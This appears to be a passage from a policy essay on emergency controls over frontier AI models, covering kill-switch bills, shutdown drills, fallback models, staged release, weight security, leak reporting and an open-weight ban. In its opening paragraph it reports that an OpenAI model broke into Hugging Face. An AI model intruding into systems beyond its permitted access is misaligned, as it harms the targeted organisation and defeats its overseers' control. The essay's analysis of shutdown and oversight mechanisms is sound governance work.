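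The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it in July, after OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face. Under the bill, the government could order these steps for risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, but it would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), offers a more detailed emergency procedure.

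| Proposal | What it could do about a hosted model already in use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Block further use | Only for an imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
| MONITOR | Less than for a new model, since its main control is approval before release | A dangerous ability may appear after approval |
| SAFE AI | Stop it by emergency order | Most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law |
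| FRONTIER | Suspend or restrict it by emergency order | No binding safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Slow, suspend or shut it down | Needs a developer that still controls the system |
| ARI's plan | Recall it from service | The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want its emergency power used only against "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would also make companies liable for unintended harm their models do to other people. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes that bill's emergency power, which would belong to the secretary of commerce.

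ARI's time limit would have made a large difference in June. The order against Fable 5 reached Anthropic on a Friday, so it would have lapsed the following Monday unless the government had gone to court. To keep the order in force, the government would have had to produce substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, but its letter to Anthropic contained no specific details.

For open-weight models, these powers could at most stop further supply. The original text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, counts offering a model to others for copying as deployment. A suspension could therefore take a model off its download page, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. The same text treats the release of weights as a significant change that calls for a new risk assessment, even if the developer has been selling access to the model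 for months. This distinction is sensible because publishing weights ends the developer's control over them.

None of these proposals was law in early December, and it isn't clear that any company or agency could carry out an emergency order smoothly. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but it is harder to settle what evidence justifies the order, who may give it and whether the procedure works.

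### Shutdown drills and fallback models

A shutdown is easy to test because a developer can demonstrate it. An inspector could give the order without warning, start a clock and stop it when no customer could get an answer. The result depends on the slowest way of reaching the model:

T = max(developer's own service, cloud partners, other companies' apps, internal use)

Suppose the developer's service goes offline in 10 minutes, a cloud partner takes two hours, and a company that has built the model into its app takes five. T is then five hours, but an inspector who tested only the developer's chat page would measure 10 minutes. For the duty to work, the developer would need contracts requiring every partner to act on the order, and the inspector would have to test the partners too.

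Checking a sample would often be enough. If 1 per cent of access points still worked after the shutdown, an inspector who tried 300 at random would find at least one with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The main objection is that a realistic drill cuts off real customers. Regulators could reduce the harm by slowing the model for a few minutes or testing on a small share of traffic at night. A partial test shows that staff know the procedure but leaves some doubt about whether every machine would respond. Outside auditors could run these tests. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

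A quick shutdown can also create false confidence. The withdrawal of Fable 5 took less than five hours, but Anthropic's older models could still find the same flaws. After each drill, the inspector should try the dangerous task on the services still available. If the task costs no more than before, the drill shows only that the company can turn off a product.

Customers need an alternative while a model is offline. In SB 1047, the California Legislature told developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A stronger rule could require a tested fallback model for customers such as hospitals. To test the fallback, a hospital could run 1,000 of its usual tasks on both models. If the main model completed 980 and the fallback 900, staff would know to expect about 100 failures per 1,000 tasks during an outage, instead of 20.

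Developers shouldn't bear this duty alone, because only the customer knows which tasks matter most. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. A similar rule for hospitals and power companies seems feasible, although testing a second model costs money and has to be repeated whenever either model changes.

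The fallback must also lack the ability that caused the withdrawal. This is fairly easy for biology, since a model can summarise patients' notes without knowing much about dangerous viruses. It is much harder for hacking. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that a fallback good enough for professional programmers would probably also be good at exploiting software.

### Staged access and tests before open release

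Staged access gives people time to discover problems while the developer can still withdraw the model. A law could require, for example, that a developer host a model for six months before publishing its weights. An inspector could easily check the dates and the number of users at each stage.

How much a stage reveals depends on its length. If a serious problem takes 60 days on average to come to light, and is equally likely to do so on any day, the chance of finding it within *t* days is

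1 − exp(−t / 60)

That gives 39 per cent after 30 days, 78 per cent after 90 and 95 per cent after 180. The 60-day figure is invented, and real problems vary. Some would never appear in a hosted model because its safeguards hide them, and others depend on changes to the weights that customers can't make. The developer could find more of these problems by giving trusted researchers the unprotected model, at some risk of a leak.

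A waiting period also has less value once somebody else publishes a similar model, as the two students did with GPT-2. A fixed period might be reasonable for an ability that no open model has, but the regulator should probably be able to shorten it if several open models already have the ability.

The second safeguard before an open release is to test what a skilled attacker could do with the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. A law could set the attacker's budget and require a government laboratory to repeat some of the tests. The California Legislature included a useful provision for this in SB 1047, requiring developers to keep enough detail about their tests for others to replicate them.

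Such a duty is easy for a rich company to meet but burdensome for a small one. It is also easy to check that the company ran the tests, but much harder to check that they were good enough, because testers who fail to bring out a dangerous ability may only have missed the right method.

The budget should also allow for later progress. If the computing needed keeps halving every eight months, a test of what a group with $1 million could do two years from now should have a budget of about $8 million. Even that wouldn't account for a new method that draws out an ability nobody has seen.

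### Security, logs and notice of a leak

Most proposals require developers to protect their weights. SB 1047 would have required reasonable protection even against sophisticated, well-funded attackers, and the U.S. House text of FRONTIER requires large developers to explain how they secure weights they haven't published. An auditor can confirm that a company has locks, access controls and trained staff, but nobody can confirm that these would stop a foreign intelligence agency.

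Some parts of security are measurable, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic said it had begun using such a limit in 2025. A 500-gigabyte model takes a little over an hour to copy at one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, it takes more than four and a half days, which gives the company a better chance to notice the transfer. An inspector could test the limit by trying to send out a dummy file of the same size. This wouldn't test whether an employee could carry the weights out on a disk.

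Logs can also reveal someone who is copying the model through its answers. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million such exchanges through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. A busy programmer might use that many, so a per-account limit would catch honest customers and miss much of the copying. The developer has to link accounts through payment details, internet addresses and timing.

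SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters keep this sort of record for seven years. A law could require the same of companies that sell access to models. An inspector could then hire people to run a mock campaign and see how far they got. A million exchanges of 2,000 tokens would cost $50,000 at $25 per million tokens, so a regulator could afford to repeat the test.

Keeping records longer also threatens privacy, because people discuss illnesses and trade secrets with chatbots. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's conversations for up to 30 days, so about two-thirds of the evidence would be gone by the end of a three-month copying campaign. Keeping only the account, time, length and payment details for longer would be a reasonable compromise. This would preserve the pattern of a campaign without storing what everyone said. However, investigators would find it harder to prove what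 the copier wanted.

If the weights get out anyway, the developer should have to report it quickly. The California Legislature set a limit of 72 hours after a developer learned of a theft or accidental release, or had good reason to believe one had happened. Anyone with the file could copy it many times in that period, but an investigation can take much longer, as Fireworks AI's did. An early notice would therefore have to be brief and leave room for corrections.

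Notifying only a government office wouldn't achieve much. Websites need the file's fingerprint to block exact copies, cloud companies need to know what to look for, and defenders need to know which ability has become available so they can repair the most exposed systems first. A public announcement could send more people looking for the file, so the developer might warn websites a few hours before everyone else.

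A duty to report thefts gives companies an incentive not to look for them. Regulators could partly correct this by also requiring monitoring and by punishing concealment more heavily than the leak itself. SB 1047 would also have protected employees who reported violations. Employees may be the only people besides the attackers who know that a company has hidden a theft.

### A duty to recall every copy

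The duties so far require a developer to do things within its power. A duty to retrieve every copy is different, because success depends on everyone who has a copy. A developer under this duty would know before publishing the weights that it could almost certainly never comply, so its only safe course would be to keep them private.

In practice, a strict recall duty is a ban on open release. Lawmakers who want a ban should write one openly, so that people can debate which models it should cover. A strict recall duty would also punish victims of theft. Mistral never chose to publish Miqu, but it would have broken such a law as soon as its customer's employee posted the file.

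A duty to make reasonable efforts would be much easier to defend. The law could give the developer 24 hours after a recall order to delete its download page, notify the main hosting companies and publish a warning. Inspectors could check each step. These steps would stop many casual users and most businesses, as takedowns already do, but lawmakers shouldn't describe them as reversing the release.

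### The argument over a ban on open release

Supporters of a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models argue that a developer can later release weights it was wrong to keep private, but can't take back weights it was wrong to publish. Safeguards offer little protection after publication, because anyone with the file can retrain the model to remove them.

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the model enables a disaster, H the cost of that disaster, *s* the share of the danger that a ban would prevent, and B the benefit people lose while the weights stay private. A ban does more good than harm if

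p × H × s > B

Suppose *p* is 1 per cent, H is $500 billion and B is $2 billion. If the ban prevents all the danger (*s* = 1), it avoids an expected loss of $5 billion and is worth its cost. If rivals publish similar models and *s* falls to 0.1, it avoids only $500 million and is not worth its cost. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well, but much of the disagreement is about *s*.

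Opponents of a ban think *s* is small. An American law wouldn't bind Alibaba, Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models American companies already use, and it might leave Chinese developers as the only suppliers of strong open models. Supporters can answer that each country's restraint looks useless while others keep publishing. China's proposed export controls on tools for making malware suggest that its government also sees some risk in unlimited release. An agreement between the United States and China would raise *s* considerably, but neither could easily check what the other was training in secret.

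Publication is easy to observe. If a company broke an agreement by posting a model, everyone would know within hours, but by then it would be too late to recall the model. A ban therefore has to work mainly by deterrence or by a court order before the release. A fine of 10 per cent of training costs, as in SB 1047, might worry a profitable company, but it would do little to deter a failing start-up that wanted attention or a government that wanted to weaken a rival's AI industry.

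The other main objection is that a ban would concentrate power. If only a few companies could hold the best models, those companies and their governments would decide who could use the models and for what. The June order showed how suddenly access can end, and ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases using criteria it hasn't specified. Hugging Face needed an open model when hosted ones refused to help it investigate an attack. Researchers would also need a company's permission to examine the strongest models.

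Developers can meet some of these needs without publishing weights. Google, for example, sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on machines in customers' own buildings, so their data doesn't have to leave. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period. But the customer would still depend on the supplier for updates and would lack the freedom to study or alter the model, which many users of open weights value most.

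An American ban would also face a challenge under the constitutional right to free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this right covers computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to defend as speech, because people don't read a model's billions of numbers to learn what someone thinks. Even if courts protected weights, the government could restrict their publication if it had a strong enough reason. A narrow ban that relied on test results would be more likely to survive than a broad one.

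The hardest practical problem is deciding which models to cover. Several proposals use 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each weight in use and each token of training text. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion weights in use:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

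That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so a ban based on it would have allowed the most influential open release of early 2025. Better methods will let even more capable models stay under the threshold. The July text of FRONTIER allowed the regulator to raise the threshold but not lower it, which would have made this problem worse. ARI wants regulators to review the figure regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

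A threshold based on ability would be fairer than one based on size. For instance, a law could forbid publishing a model if testers with a set budget could get it to guide a beginner through most of the work of producing a dangerous virus. This would allow a large but harmless model and block a small, specialised one that is dangerous. But the threshold would have every weakness of worst-case tests, and developers would have an incentive to dispute each result.

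The ban wouldn't need to be permanent. A regulator could lift it once other open models had the same ability or once defenders had prepared. A year might be enough for software flaws in industries that fix them quickly. Biology has no equivalent of a software update for everyone at risk, so a delay would help only if governments used it to extend DNA screening and build up supplies of vaccines and protective equipment. Some dangerous models might have to stay private for much longer.
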